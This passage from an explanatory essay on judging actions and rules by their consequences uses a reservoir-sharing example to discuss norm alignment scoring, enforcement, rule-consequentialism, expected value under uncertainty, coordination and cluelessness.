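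A single set of weights would have served many of these travellers poorly. Averaging the three groups' weights by size gives comfort about 0.69, time 0.18 and cost 0.13, but the best-fitting single set gave time and cost almost no weight. Even with the groups identified, we would still have to decide how much each should count. If the same method found that one group of farms valued stored water at w = 1.5 and another at w = 0.5, A's restraint would score +1 for the first group and −1 for the second. If we weighted the groups by size, the larger group's score would determine whether the total was positive or negative. If we weighted them equally, the total would be zero.

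In 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested a version for sequences of decisions, which collects more comparisons from agents as it learns. Their simulated firefighters had five different sets of weights, and the method usually found four groups. These groups' weights predicted 96.8% of the agents' preferences, compared with 92.2% for an existing method. For simulated drivers with 14 different sets of weights, it found four to six groups and predicted 90.8% of preferences, compared with 89.0% for the existing method. Some groups with different weights behaved identically, and results varied between runs. The simulated agents combined their values by a weighted sum, as the method assumes, so the tests did not measure how well it would work for people who refuse to trade one value against another. The researchers suggest studying weights that change with the situation. These would suit a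 farmer who cares little about stored water in a wet spring but a great deal in a dry summer.

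## How rules alter an action's effect and how rules are scored

When farm A draws 4 units instead of 10, the reservoir ends the month 6 units higher if the farms cannot transfer their allowances. If farm B may take what A leaves, and takes 4 units, the reservoir ends only 2 units higher. The transfer rule changes the effect of A's action even though A draws the same amount in both cases.

An assessor therefore needs to know the rules before working out what an act did. In Sierra and colleagues' model, a set of norms turns one transition system into another, which they call a normative world. In their example, a worker with savings of x receives a salary. Without taxes the worker ends up with x + salary, but with a 20% income tax the same event leads to x + 0.8 × salary. The tax changes where an existing transition leads. A rule that allows transfers adds new transitions in which B draws more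 than 10 units, and B decides whether to take one of them.

### Preventing an act and punishing it

A rule can also remove arrows. Criado, Argente and colleagues call this regimentation in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*. The system makes the forbidden act impossible, like a pump that locks after 10 units. The alternative is enforcement, where an agent can break the rule but may face a penalty if caught. *Ubi Lex Ibi Poena* ("where there is law, there is punishment") presents the same two options for regulated software systems.

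A regimented rule leaves no breach to assess, but an enforced one does. Montes and Sierra treat regimentation as the extreme case of enforcement, in which detection is certain. This is right only if the penalty is large enough to deter. If A draws 12 units instead of its permitted 10, the extra water gives it 2 more units of harvest, so A gains by breaking the rule whenever

2 > (chance of detection) × (fine).

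With a fine of 1 unit, A gains even if the regulator notices every breach, so the fine works like a price. If the regulator notices one breach in four, the fine must be at least 8 units to remove the gain.

Criado and colleagues found limits to regimentation when they built mWater, a simulated market for water rights based on Spanish law. In one case, a farmer sells the right to some water, and neither party registers the sale, although national law requires it within fifteen days. The farmer then sells the same right to a second buyer for an overlapping period, and this buyer registers the sale. When the second buyer's period begins, no water is available because the first buyer is already using it.

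The software cannot block the double sale, because local rules leave registration to the parties and the earlier sale was never recorded. Criado and colleagues add a grievance procedure instead. The buyer without water complains, a jury hears both buyers, and it penalises the farmer and the buyer who failed to register. Criado and colleagues say such double sales happen in Spain because nobody can monitor every negotiation. They also think it can be better to leave some rules breakable, partly because agents sometimes break rules to make the organisation work better.

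### Scoring a rule by the steps taken under it

Judging a rule means considering everything that may happen under it, whereas judging an act means considering one choice. Sierra and colleagues define the alignment of a norm with a value as the average score of the steps that agents can take in the normative world:

alignment = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every step of every path) / (total number of steps).

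There are usually too many paths to list, so the calculation uses x randomly sampled paths of length l and divides the sum by x · l. A positive result means the steps tend to lead to states the agent prefers. Prf and the alignment are both specific to an agent, so two farms can score the same rule differently.

Suppose each path in the reservoir example lasts one month, the step score is the change in the water score, and A is equally likely to draw 4 or 10 units. If the rules forbid transfers, the month ends at 66 or 60 units, and the water score falls from 1 to 0.32 or 0.20. The alignment is the average of −0.68 and −0.80, which is −0.74. If the rules allow transfers, the month ends at 62 or 60 units, the changes are −0.76 and −0.80, and the alignment is −0.78. Forbidding transfers is therefore better aligned with a secure water supply, by 0.04.

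But this assumes that A saves equally often under both rules. If B has to pay for the water it takes over, A may save every month when transfers are legal and never when they are not. The alignments are then −0.76 with transfers and −0.80 without, so the ranking reverses. Sierra and colleagues treat agents' choices as equally likely for simplicity, but acknowledge that they rarely are. They suggest giving more weight to more likely paths when the probabilities are known. Some assessors may also want to give the distant future more weight, or to prefer steady improvement to a path that fluctuates but has the same average.

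### Taxing the prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues test the formula on their repeated prisoner's dilemma, using three norms. The first imposes no tax. The flat tax takes a third of every gain. The incremental tax takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, 3 from a gain of 6, and 5 from a gain of 9. The players then keep these amounts in each round:

| Moves | No tax | Flat tax | Incremental tax |
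|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 4 each | 3 each |
| Both defect | 3 each | 2 each | 3 each |
| One defects | 9 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 4 and 0 |

On the equal-gains formula, which compares the gap between the players with the larger of their two totals, the flat tax changes nothing. It multiplies every total by 2/3, so the gap and the larger total shrink in the same proportion. Suppose both players cooperate in the opening round and one of them defects in the next:

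- *No tax*: the totals go from (6, 6) to (15, 6), and the step scores 0 − 9/15 = −0.6.
- *Flat tax*: the totals go from (4, 4) to (10, 4), and the step scores 0 − 6/10 = −0.6.
- *Incremental tax*: the totals go from (3, 3) to (7, 3), and the step scores 0 − 4/7, or about −0.57.

The incremental tax helps because it takes more than half of the 9 that a lone defector gains, but at most half of what the players gain when they make the same move. So if the tax doesn't change how they play, their totals are always at least as equal, in relative terms, as they would be without it.

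Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 ten-round games for each case. In some cases both players chose their moves at random, and in others one player always made the same move. On the equal-gains formula, the incremental tax scored highest whenever one player's move was fixed, and the other two norms tied. Sierra and colleagues found no preferred norm when both players chose at random, although the incremental tax should still score slightly higher on this formula.

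The other three formulas for equality also depend only on ratios, so the flat tax should tie with no tax on all of them. Yet in the published results, it ranks below no tax on the own-gain formula in at least two cases. Sampling noise might explain this, or the program may have avoided dividing by zero at the start of the game in a way that broke the tie.

A more serious limitation is that the simulated players move at random and don't respond to the taxes, even though Sierra and colleagues regard norms as incentives that change what people do. If both players cared only about their own gains in each round, they would defect under all three norms, because each gains more by defecting whatever the other does. Their totals would then always be equal, and no norm would score better than another. A tax of 4 applied only to gains of 9 would give two players who were already cooperating a reason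 to continue, since defecting against a cooperator would then yield 5, while cooperating would yield 6.

### Scoring a rule by where it leads

Montes and Sierra score a set of rules by the final state alone. The agents follow the rules for a fixed number of steps, and the alignment is

alignment = expected value of f_v(final state),

where f_v is the function that scores a state for the value v.

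This gives the same ranking of rules as the average step score under certain conditions. If each step score is a difference of f_v, the scores along a path add up to the change from its start to its end. If all paths also start in the same state s₀ and have the same length l, and both methods use the same probabilities for the paths, then

average step score = (expected f_v of the final state − f_v(s₀)) / l.

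The starting score and the length are the same for every rule, so they don't affect the ranking. In the reservoir example, where A saves half the time, the expected final water score is 0.26 without transfers and 0.22 with them, again a difference of 0.04.

The rankings can differ if paths vary in length. For example, under one rule, half of all paths take one month and raise the score by 0.4, while the other half take four months and leave it unchanged. The average path raises the score by 0.2, but the average monthly step raises it by only 0.4/5 = 0.08. A second rule always raises the score by 0.1 in a single month, so it ranks higher than the first by average step but lower by average path. The rankings can also differ if the step scores come from a formula, such as own gain, that isn't derived from a function of the state.

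### A society of taxpayers and evaders

Montes and Sierra use the end-state formula to search for good tax rules for their society of 200 agents, ten of whom always try to evade tax. The agents start with random wealth between 0 and 100. At every step they pay tax into a common fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the agents get it back. The rules set a tax rate for each fifth of the population by wealth, the share of the fund each fifth gets back, the chance of catching an evader, and the fine.

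The researchers ran a genetic algorithm, a search method that starts with random sets of rules and repeatedly combines the most successful ones. They scored each set on 500 simulated runs of 10 steps each. The table lists the best rules the search found for equality, for fairness (which here means that evaders end up poor), and for the product of the two scores. The percentages are listed from the poorest fifth to the richest.

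| Aim | Tax rates (%) | Shares returned (%) | Chance of being caught | Fine rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.93 |
| Product | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.66 |

The equality score of 0.95 includes the 0.34 the society scored before any tax, so the rules added 0.61. They added 1.52 to the fairness score, which started at −0.59. That starting score is close to what random placement of evaders would give, about −0.6, since each evader would have a one in five chance of being in the poorest fifth.

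The rules for equality are close to a flat tax whose proceeds are shared out roughly equally. If everyone paid 27% and got an equal share back, the gap between any two honest agents would shrink by 27% at each step, to about 4% of its original size after ten steps. The flat tax in the prisoner's dilemma didn't narrow gaps this way because nobody got the money back.

Montes and Sierra also calculate each rule's Shapley value, its share of the improvement the rules produce together. For equality, the tax rates get 0.50 of the total 0.61, and the rule for returning the money gets 0.03. They suggest that the gaps in wealth shrink as soon as agents pay their taxes, but a nearly flat tax by itself barely changes the Gini index. The low figure for returning the money more likely reflects their choice of baseline, a society that has no taxes, detection or fines but would already return any fund in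 equal shares. Detection and fines get 0.07 and 0.01, so the 44% and 61% in the table mean little.

The rules for fairness work in a less obvious way. Their fine is slightly lower than in the rules for equality, and their chance of catching evaders is almost the same. Evaders end up poor largely because the rules heavily tax the two richest fifths, where uncaught evaders tend to end up, and send most of the money to the middle. The poorest fifth pays almost nothing and gets almost nothing back, so evaders who fall into it stay there, as do the honest agents in it. Few people would call this outcome fair, but the score depends only on where the evaders finish.

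The evaders in this society also try to evade at every step, however high the fine, and the other agents never do. Detection and fines can therefore punish evasion but not deter it. Montes and Sierra expect the best rules to change if agents can decide whether to comply.

### Paying for restraint

Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, simulates an agent that does respond to incentives. It moves along a line towards a goal and can go fast, go slowly or take a detour. Going fast pollutes heavily and going slowly pollutes less. The detour lowers the agent's reward but reduces the pollution that has built up. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal quickly, while pollution lowers the reward of a second party, the principal. Welfare is the sum of their rewards.

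Without a subsidy, the agent learned by trial and error to go fast most of the time, pollution built up, and welfare was low. The principal then offered a fixed subsidy to cover the agent's cost of taking the detour. The agent took the detour more often, especially early on. Average welfare rose and final pollution fell. The agent gains exactly what the principal pays, so the subsidy itself adds nothing to welfare, and the whole improvement came from the change in behaviour.

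Helou also gives a formula for the smallest payment that makes an action worthwhile to the agent. It is the agent's long-run reward from its best alternative minus its long-run reward from that action, or zero if the action is already best. Farm A gives up 6 units of harvest by drawing 4 instead of 10, so the operator has to pay it at least 6. Whether that subsidy is good value can depend on the rules, because it leaves 6 more units in the reservoir if transfers are forbidden, but only 2 if B takes over part of A's allowance.

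### Breaking a rule and improving the state

So far the rules have been the thing to assess. An observer may instead have to assess an act that breaks a rule and does good. Suppose the village's grain store catches fire, with grain inside worth 20 units of harvest. A has already drawn its permitted 10 units this month, but pumps another 4 to put the fire out. The reservoir ends at 56 instead of 60. If a unit of stored water is worth 1.5 units of harvest, the breach changes the state by

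20 − 4 × 1.5 = +14.

If A's pump had locked after 10 units, the store would have burnt down.

Sileno and Zurek treat norms as constraints and values as objectives. In their model, the norms mark out an acceptable region of actions, and the agent chooses the action in that region that best promotes its values:

best action in s = the action a with the highest v(s, a) among those acceptable in s.

The region depends partly on whether the system is permissive, accepting whatever the norms do not forbid, or restrictive, accepting only what they expressly permit or require. Drawing 14 units falls outside the region either way, so in this model A's best option is to obey the permit and leave the fire alone. An agent with no constraints, which Sileno and Zurek call purely consequentialist, would pump the water.

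They recognise that constraints can exclude very valuable acts, and allow values to determine which norm is overridden when norms conflict. If a bylaw obliged anyone with a pump to fight fires, A could not obey both the bylaw and the permit, and no action would be acceptable. One method they mention is to override a norm only if the gain, or the harm avoided, exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10 units, fighting the fire would justify breaking the permit.

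A threshold makes sense because A may overestimate the good it is doing, especially when it also stands to benefit, and a large gain leaves more room for error. However, in the model as sketched, the override applies only when norms conflict. Without the bylaw there is no conflict, so the permit stands even though the fire is just as bad. It seems better to apply the threshold to any breach, whether or not there is a written competing duty.

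Either way, the observer has two findings to report, that A broke its permit and that the state is better by 14 units. A might be fined for the breach and thanked for the improvement without contradiction.

### Judging the act by the best rules

Rule-consequentialists use consequences to choose rules, and then use those rules to judge acts. In one formulation, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), an act is wrong if and only if it breaks the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. "Overwhelming majority" might mean about 90%. If rule-consequentialists assumed that everyone accepted and obeyed the code, they would have no use for rules about punishment, because there would be no one to punish.

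This test applies the best possible code, which may differ from the law. A's permit matters only if that code would require people to obey permits, and even then the code might include an exception for fires.

Act-consequentialists judge each act by its own results, but they too usually want people to decide by following rules. People often lack the information to calculate results, getting it may take more effort than the decision is worth, and they make mistakes, especially in their own favour. People might also stop relying on each other if everyone knew that their neighbours would steal or break a promise whenever they thought it was for the best, though Peter Singer and David Lewis have both argued that trust would survive. The remaining dispute is about what makes an act wrong. An act-consequentialist can say that following the permit is a good habit but that A was still right to break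 it.

A standard objection to rule-consequentialism is that it collapses into act-consequentialism. Whenever breaking a rule would do more good than following it, adding an exception for that case seems to improve the rule. If we keep adding exceptions, the rules become more complicated and end up requiring the same acts as act-consequentialism.

The encyclopedia replies that the test must count the burdens of teaching and accepting the code as well as the benefits of obeying it. Long rules are hard to learn, and every exception tempts people to decide that it applies to them. Suppose a fire like the one in the village breaks out once every four years, and that without an exception the farms would let the store burn. An exception for fires then gains 14 units every 48 months, or about 0.29 a month. But if each farm also invents a fire once a year to draw 2 extra units for its own fields,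 each false claim adds 2 units of harvest and uses water worth 3. The three farms together lose 0.25 a month this way, so the exception is barely worth having. If each farm invents a fire twice a year, the loss is 0.5 a month and the simple rule is better.

This seems a good answer to the charge of collapse, since it gives a reason to stop adding exceptions, but it is still odd to condemn an act that everyone knows did good. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* discusses the complaint that, if the good is what justifies the rules, it is "rather arbitrary" not to judge acts by the good they do. The complaint is strongest against people who adopt the theory because they want to maximise the good. Others adopt it because it explains ordinary moral rules, such as those against lying and stealing, better than its rivals do, and have no prior commitment to maximising anything.

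### Whether a breach spreads

An act-consequentialist also has a reason to worry about rule-breaking, because other people may copy it. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports experiments with 14,034 participants in all. In the baseline condition, 55–70% of people followed an arbitrary rule even though they lost something by doing so. The paper attributes conformity to respect for rules as such, incentives, social expectations, and concern for others. A regulator who relies on fines alone therefore ignores much of what makes people comply.

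*Group identity and peer effects in rule following* found in experiments that people broke a rule more often after seeing others break it, although most still complied. It made no difference whether the rule-breaker belonged to the participant's own group. In *Contagion and escalation of rule violations*, major violations had a strong effect on compliance, especially when the person responsible was socially close to the observer. The two findings may be compatible, since members of the same group aren't necessarily close.

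The study of escalation also found that many participants who saw a minor violation copied it, and a few went further. In its simulations, even rare escalation could turn widespread compliance into widespread rule-breaking. The harm from a small breach may therefore depend less on the average onlooker than on the few who respond with a larger breach.

At the reservoir, suppose that after the fire B and C each start to draw 2 units more than their permits allow. Each causes the valley a net loss of 1 unit a month, so together they cancel A's gain of 14 in seven months. That loss would be part of the total effect of A's act. But B and C can see that A broke the rule to save the village's grain, which gives them little excuse to overdraw for their own fields. A's breach therefore probably leads to less overdrawing by others than it would if A had overdrawn for profit.

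The two theories differ more clearly when a breach is secret. If A pumps at night and nobody ever finds out, the breach cannot weaken anyone's compliance, so an act-consequentialist can ignore that harm. A rule-consequentialist asks what would happen if people generally accepted a rule that allowed secret breaches. Since everyone would know about the rule, the farms would have reason to distrust each other's meters even in months when nobody cheated.

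### Changing the rule

If a rule often forbids acts that would do good, it may be better to change the rule. Sileno and Zurek regard checking the norms as a separate task that any regulated system has to keep doing. They suggest asking whether the acts a norm requires meet each agent's minimum for each value that agent cares about. An agent finds an obligation strongly acceptable if the required act meets all of these minimums, weakly acceptable if it meets only some, and strongly unacceptable if it meets none.

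*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating breaches as evidence about the rules. It defines equilibrium as a condition in which people can obey the norms and act on their values at the same time. One breach may be noise, but a pattern suggests that the norms conflict with people's values. The paper also proposes that agents be able to test a norm deliberately, through low-risk breaches that promote some value and come with a justification. If three farms in three years break their permits to fight fires and report it the next morning, the regulator has good grounds for adding an exception and some idea of how often the farms would use it.

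Widespread compliance is weaker evidence that a rule is good, because people may obey out of fear of the penalty. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want measures that distinguish fear from acceptance. They also warn against revising norms too readily, because an organisation that follows every passing demand may leave its members unable to coordinate. For this reason, they want people to reconsider their own values as well. Their paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments. They note that nobody yet has a formal account of how much misalignment should trigger a change.

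Their proposal also gives regulators a reason to be careful with regimentation. If every pump locks after 10 units, no farm can break its permit, so the records show perfect compliance even in a month when the store burns down. The regulator would have to learn about the problem another way, for instance by letting farms file a request each time the lock stops them.

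## Judging an action before its results are known

When farm A broke its permit to fight the fire in the grain store, it saved grain worth 20 units of harvest with water worth 6. But A had to start pumping before it knew whether 4 units of water would be enough. If the chance of success was p, the expected gain (the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities) was

20p − 6,

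which is positive if p is above 0.3. With an 80% chance of success, the expected gain is 10 units. In the other 20% of cases the store burns down anyway, and an assessor who looks only at the result will find that A made things worse by 6 units. Pumping was still the sensible choice.

### The three drugs

The philosophers Donald Regan and Frank Jackson described cases in which the action with the best expected result is certain not to turn out best. Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, discusses Michael Zimmerman's numerical version. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B will partly cure him. One of drugs A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him. Drug A is the cure, but Jill's evidence doesn't favour A over C.

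| Option | Possible results | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

Most people think Jill should prescribe drug B, even though she knows one of the other drugs would be better. Choosing well therefore can't mean choosing the option most likely to turn out best, since drug B has no chance of that.

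Objectivists hold that the right action is the one that would actually have the best results, which in Jill's case is drug A. Fred Feldman accepts this verdict even there. Prospectivists hold that the right action is the best one given what the agent could know, which usually means the one with the highest expected value. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, defends prospectivism but accepts that people use "right" in both senses, for different purposes. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she may say that drug A would have been right, because she wants to do better next time. John may say that she was right to prescribe drug B, because he wants his doctors to act rationally. Neither is mistaken, just as an observer may find that farm A's restraint turned out badly while A correctly maintains that it chose well.

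Zimmerman wants a single answer and argues that it must be the prospective one. He says that a conscientious person never deliberately does what they believe is wrong, and that Jill would conscientiously choose drug B, so choosing it can't be wrong. Smith replies that the same argument can be used against prospectivism. Harry, another doctor, can do nothing for a patient's tremor or try one of two treatments. He doesn't know the probabilities, but he knows that the worst possible result is −30 if he does nothing, −110 with one treatment and −160 with the other. A reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing doesn't have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor might still choose to do nothing in order to avoid the worst results, even though that choice is wrong according to prospectivism.

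Harry's caution may be the worse choice. In Smith's illustration of what the colleague might know, doing nothing has an expected value of −24 and the first treatment has an expected value of 7, so Harry would do better to ask for the probabilities. If he can't get them, he still has to choose without them. Smith concludes only that Zimmerman's argument fails, because the same argument would defeat any standard that an agent sometimes lacks the information to apply.

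A good result doesn't excuse a reckless choice. Mason imagines a driver who speeds through a junction at night and happens to meet no other car. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) describes the reverse case. An error in a patient's chart leads an anaesthetist to believe that the patient's stomach is empty. She gives the anaesthetic, and the patient dies. She caused the death, but Ramírez Abarca and Broersen don't consider her culpable, because her belief was justified.

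An assessor also has to decide whose beliefs to use. The agent's own beliefs may be unreasonable, and no one can be expected to be fully rational. Mason suggests using the beliefs and probability estimates of a reasonable agent in the same position. If farm A never checks the weather forecast, the regulator can judge its draw as if it had checked.

### Horty's dominance test

Farm A may have no idea what B and C will do. The philosopher John Horty proposed a test that doesn't require any predictions about other agents. One action is better than another if its results are at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case. An action is optimal if no alternative is better in this sense, and an agent ought to bring about any result that all its optimal actions guarantee. Horty adapted this ordering from the study of choice under uncertainty, as he explains in *Agency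 and obligation*.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* (2019), course notes on the logic of obligation, shows why the simpler rule of doing whatever one does in the best possible future is unsatisfactory. If a gambler wins in that future, the rule requires gambling, even if losing scores −20 and not playing guarantees a score of 5. Horty's test doesn't require gambling here, because losing is worse than not playing.

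The test works well when the agent's action has the same kind of effect in every case. If only the water level matters and the farms cannot transfer their allowances, drawing 4 units instead of 10 leaves 6 more in the reservoir whatever B and C draw, so A ought to draw 4. But for Jill, the test only rules out prescribing nothing, which is worse than drug B. All three drugs still count as optimal, because each dangerous drug might turn out better than drug B.

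It also often doesn't determine what each person should do when people need to coordinate. In an example from the Ruhr notes, Rick and Morty are organising a party and should invite two guests. Each can invite one guest or nobody. The result scores 10 if they invite different guests, 2 if they both invite the same one, 1 if only one of them sends an invitation, and 0 if neither does. Inviting someone is always better than doing nothing, so each ought to invite one of the guests. The test doesn't determine which, because the better choice depends on whom the other invites. As a pair, they ought to invite both guests, but they can fail to do so even if each does everything the test requires of him, because they may both invite the same one.

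Farms A and C have a similar problem in a month when the fish need 65 units and B draws 10. Suppose both want the total value of the harvest and the fish to be as high as possible, again counting the fish as 20 units:

| | C draws 4 | C draws 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A draws 4 | 38 | 44 |
| A draws 10 | 44 | 30 |

Drawing 4 is better for A's purposes if C draws 10, and worse if C draws 4. A can therefore conclude from the test only that it ought to draw either 4 or 10, which it already knew.

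The formal version of the test can give no verdict even when one action is better in every circumstance. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's definition requires that, for each combination of the others' choices, every possible result of one action be at least as good as every possible result of the other. Suppose B and C draw 10 and either 10 or 18 units evaporate. Drawing 4 leaves 66 or 58 units, and drawing 10 leaves 60 or 52. Drawing 4 leaves 6 more units in any weather, but the test gives no verdict because 58 is less than 60. Treating the weather as another agent can fix this.

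### When the cases depend on the choice

Horty's framework assumes that any choice by one agent can occur with any choice by the others. The Ruhr notes warn that reasoning case by case can fail if the agent's action affects which case occurs. For example, spiteful farm B draws an extra 12 units whenever A draws 4. If B draws 10, the reservoir ends at 66 when A draws 4 and at 60 when A draws 10. If B draws 22, the levels are 54 and 48. Drawing 4 looks better by 6 units in both cases. But B draws 22 when A draws 4 and 10 when A draws 10, so drawing 4 leads to 54 and drawing 10 leads to 60.

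It is harder to say what to do when the agent's choice is evidence about the case but doesn't influence it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 90% of the time offers you a closed box and an open one containing €1,000. If she predicted that you would take only the closed box, she has put €1,000,000 in it. If she predicted that you would take both, she has left it empty. Taking both gives you €1,000 more whatever is in the closed box. Yet if you use your choice as evidence about her prediction, the expected values are

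closed box only: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = €900,000
both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = €101,000.

The Ruhr notes don't try to settle which calculation to follow. With spiteful B the answer is clear, because A's draw causes B's response.

### Predicting the other farms

If A can estimate how likely C is to save water, it can do better than the dominance test. Let p be the chance that C draws 4. A's two options then have expected values of

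draw 4: 38p + 44(1 − p) = 44 − 6p
draw 10: 44p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 14p.

Drawing 4 is better if p is below 0.7. With p at 0.5, the expected total is 41 if A draws 4 and 37 if it draws 10, so A should draw 4. If C then also draws 4, the total is 38 and A would have done better by drawing 10, but drawing 4 was still the better choice given the information A had.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add this kind of reasoning to Horty's logic. In their version, an agent ought to bring about any result that is guaranteed by every action with the highest expected value, given the agent's beliefs. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) applies a related logic to programs that learn by trial and error. The program maximises a score for its mission, such as getting somewhere quickly, subject to an obligation that rules out some kinds of behaviour.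 The obligation comes from maximising a second measure of expected value.

The expected-value method is only as good as its estimate of p. A could base that estimate on C's past behaviour, but C may behave differently in a drought. A could instead work out what C would gain from each choice, but that requires knowing what C wants and what C expects A to do.

Past behaviour is an especially poor guide when C is also using it to predict A. Suppose each farm has drawn 4 in 8 of the last 10 months, and the operator restocks the fish each month. A estimates p at 0.8 and draws 10, relying on C to save. C reasons the same way about A and also draws 10, and the fish die. The next month, each farm sees that the other has saved in 8 of 11 months, or about 73%, so both draw 10 again. The figure then falls to 8 of 12, or 67%, and both save.

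If they continue like this, both farms save in the same months, about 70% of the time. Each farm's estimate of how often the other saves is accurate, but the total is always 38 or 30, never 44, and averages about 35.6. If each farm independently saved in a random 70% of months, the average would be 39.8, because in some months only one would save and the total would be 44.

A might eventually notice that C always does what A does. If A treats its own choice as evidence about C's, it will expect a total of 38 if it draws 4 and 30 if it draws 10, so it will save every month. This is the same reasoning that supports taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. If C does the same, they get 38 every month, which is better than before but still wastes 6 units. A would do better to tell C that A will save in odd months and C should save in even ones. Since both care about the same total, C has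 no reason to doubt the offer, and they get 44 every month. If their interests conflicted, C would also have to ask whether A had a reason to lie.

### Results that arrive later

Suppose A can repair a leaking irrigation channel. The work costs 1 unit of harvest this month and adds 3 units two months later. An assessor who looks only at this month will score the repair −1, and one who waits for the later harvest will score it +2. If the assessor discounts each month's delay by a factor γ, the repair is worth doing when

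−1 + 3γ² > 0,

which means that γ has to be above 1/√3, or about 0.58.

An agent with a monthly discount factor of 0.58 is very impatient, since it would require about 73% interest a month to wait. But even a small discount can matter a lot over a longer period. If the extra 3 units arrive after ten years, the repair is worth doing only if γ is above about 0.991. A monthly factor of 0.99 is too low because it reduces the value of those 3 units to about 0.9.

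The right discount factor depends partly on why later results should count for less. If the reason is that the channel may collapse before it produces anything, the discount accounts for the probability of collapse, and an assessor who has already included that probability shouldn't discount for it again. If the reason is that people prefer to have things sooner, the assessor has to decide whether that preference should count when the costs and benefits go to different people.

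Programs that learn by trial and error often discount in this way. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) connects its logic of obligation to Bellman optimality, under which an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best the program can expect to do from the next state.

The value of an action can depend on what the agent does later. Suppose the channel is useful only if A comes back next month to seal the joints, at negligible cost. If the probability that A does so is q, the expected gain without discounting is 3q − 1, which is positive only if q is above one third. Actualists hold that A's obligation this month depends on what A will in fact do next month, so it shouldn't start the job if it won't finish. Possibilists hold that A should start because it can finish. Horty analyses this dispute in *Strategic Oughts* (2001) using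 strategies, which assign an action to each moment of choice. To estimate results, A has to predict its own behaviour as it would C's, because otherwise a farm that always abandons its repairs would start a new one every month.

It also matters whether the assessor judges only the final state or every state along the way. Harvests can simply be added up, because each month's harvest is new. A water level carries over from month to month. Suppose filling the repaired channel takes 1 unit out of the reservoir now and brings back 3 units two months later. Compared with no repair, the level at the end of each month differs by

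−1, −1, +2.

The final state is better by 2 units, but the average over the three months is no better. If the extra 2 units stay in the reservoir for another three months, the average difference over the six months rises to 1 unit. Averaging is appropriate if the water is useful while it is in the reservoir, for example as a habitat for fish. If it is useful only when someone draws it, averaging counts the same unit again each month, so the final state is a better guide.

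Wyner and colleagues test single actions and leave planning several actions ahead to later work. An agent that applied their test at each step might never repair the channel, because the first state after the repair is worse. To avoid this, the agent has to evaluate the whole plan.

### Effects too distant to foresee

The repair has a known end date, but most actions keep having effects long after anyone stops checking. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that these effects make consequentialism useless as a guide to what is right. Shiller quotes his example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. Richard, a bandit raiding a village in southern Germany around 100 BC, spares a pregnant woman. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's mercy is one of the causes of the deaths Hitler brought about.

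Even trivial actions can change who is born, and therefore everything those people and their descendants do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out an argument against consequentialism based on this. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, it is almost impossible to know whether Hitler acted wrongly, since the Holocaust also changed who was born afterwards. But we do know he acted wrongly, so consequentialism must be false.

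Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that we can't count on an action's distant effects to fade away or cancel out. Changing who is born affects more people in each generation, and random effects usually don't cancel out exactly. Suppose A's restraint has a foreseeable benefit of 6 units and 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The unforeseeable effects will typically add up to about 80 units in one direction or the other, so there is about a 47% chance that they will make A's restraint harmful overall.

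The expected benefit is still 6 units, because each unforeseeable effect has an expected value of 0. Greaves gives this reply to what she calls simple cluelessness. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator, but so might not helping her. We have no reason to think one more likely than the other, so these possibilities make no difference to the expected values. The MIT notes make a related point, that a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives may also be at stake.

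This reply relies on a principle of indifference, which requires equal probabilities for possibilities that our evidence doesn't distinguish. Lenman rejects the principle, and an unrestricted version leads to contradictions. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of 1/2, but dividing them into ten colours gives it 1/10. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be right, even if nobody yet knows how to state it. People use similar reasoning when they assign equal chances to the two sides of an unfamiliar coin or interpret a medical trial. Elinor Mason had argued in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that the principle has no independent defence, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality. If so, Lenman's objection is no more a problem for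 consequentialists than for anyone else who makes decisions.

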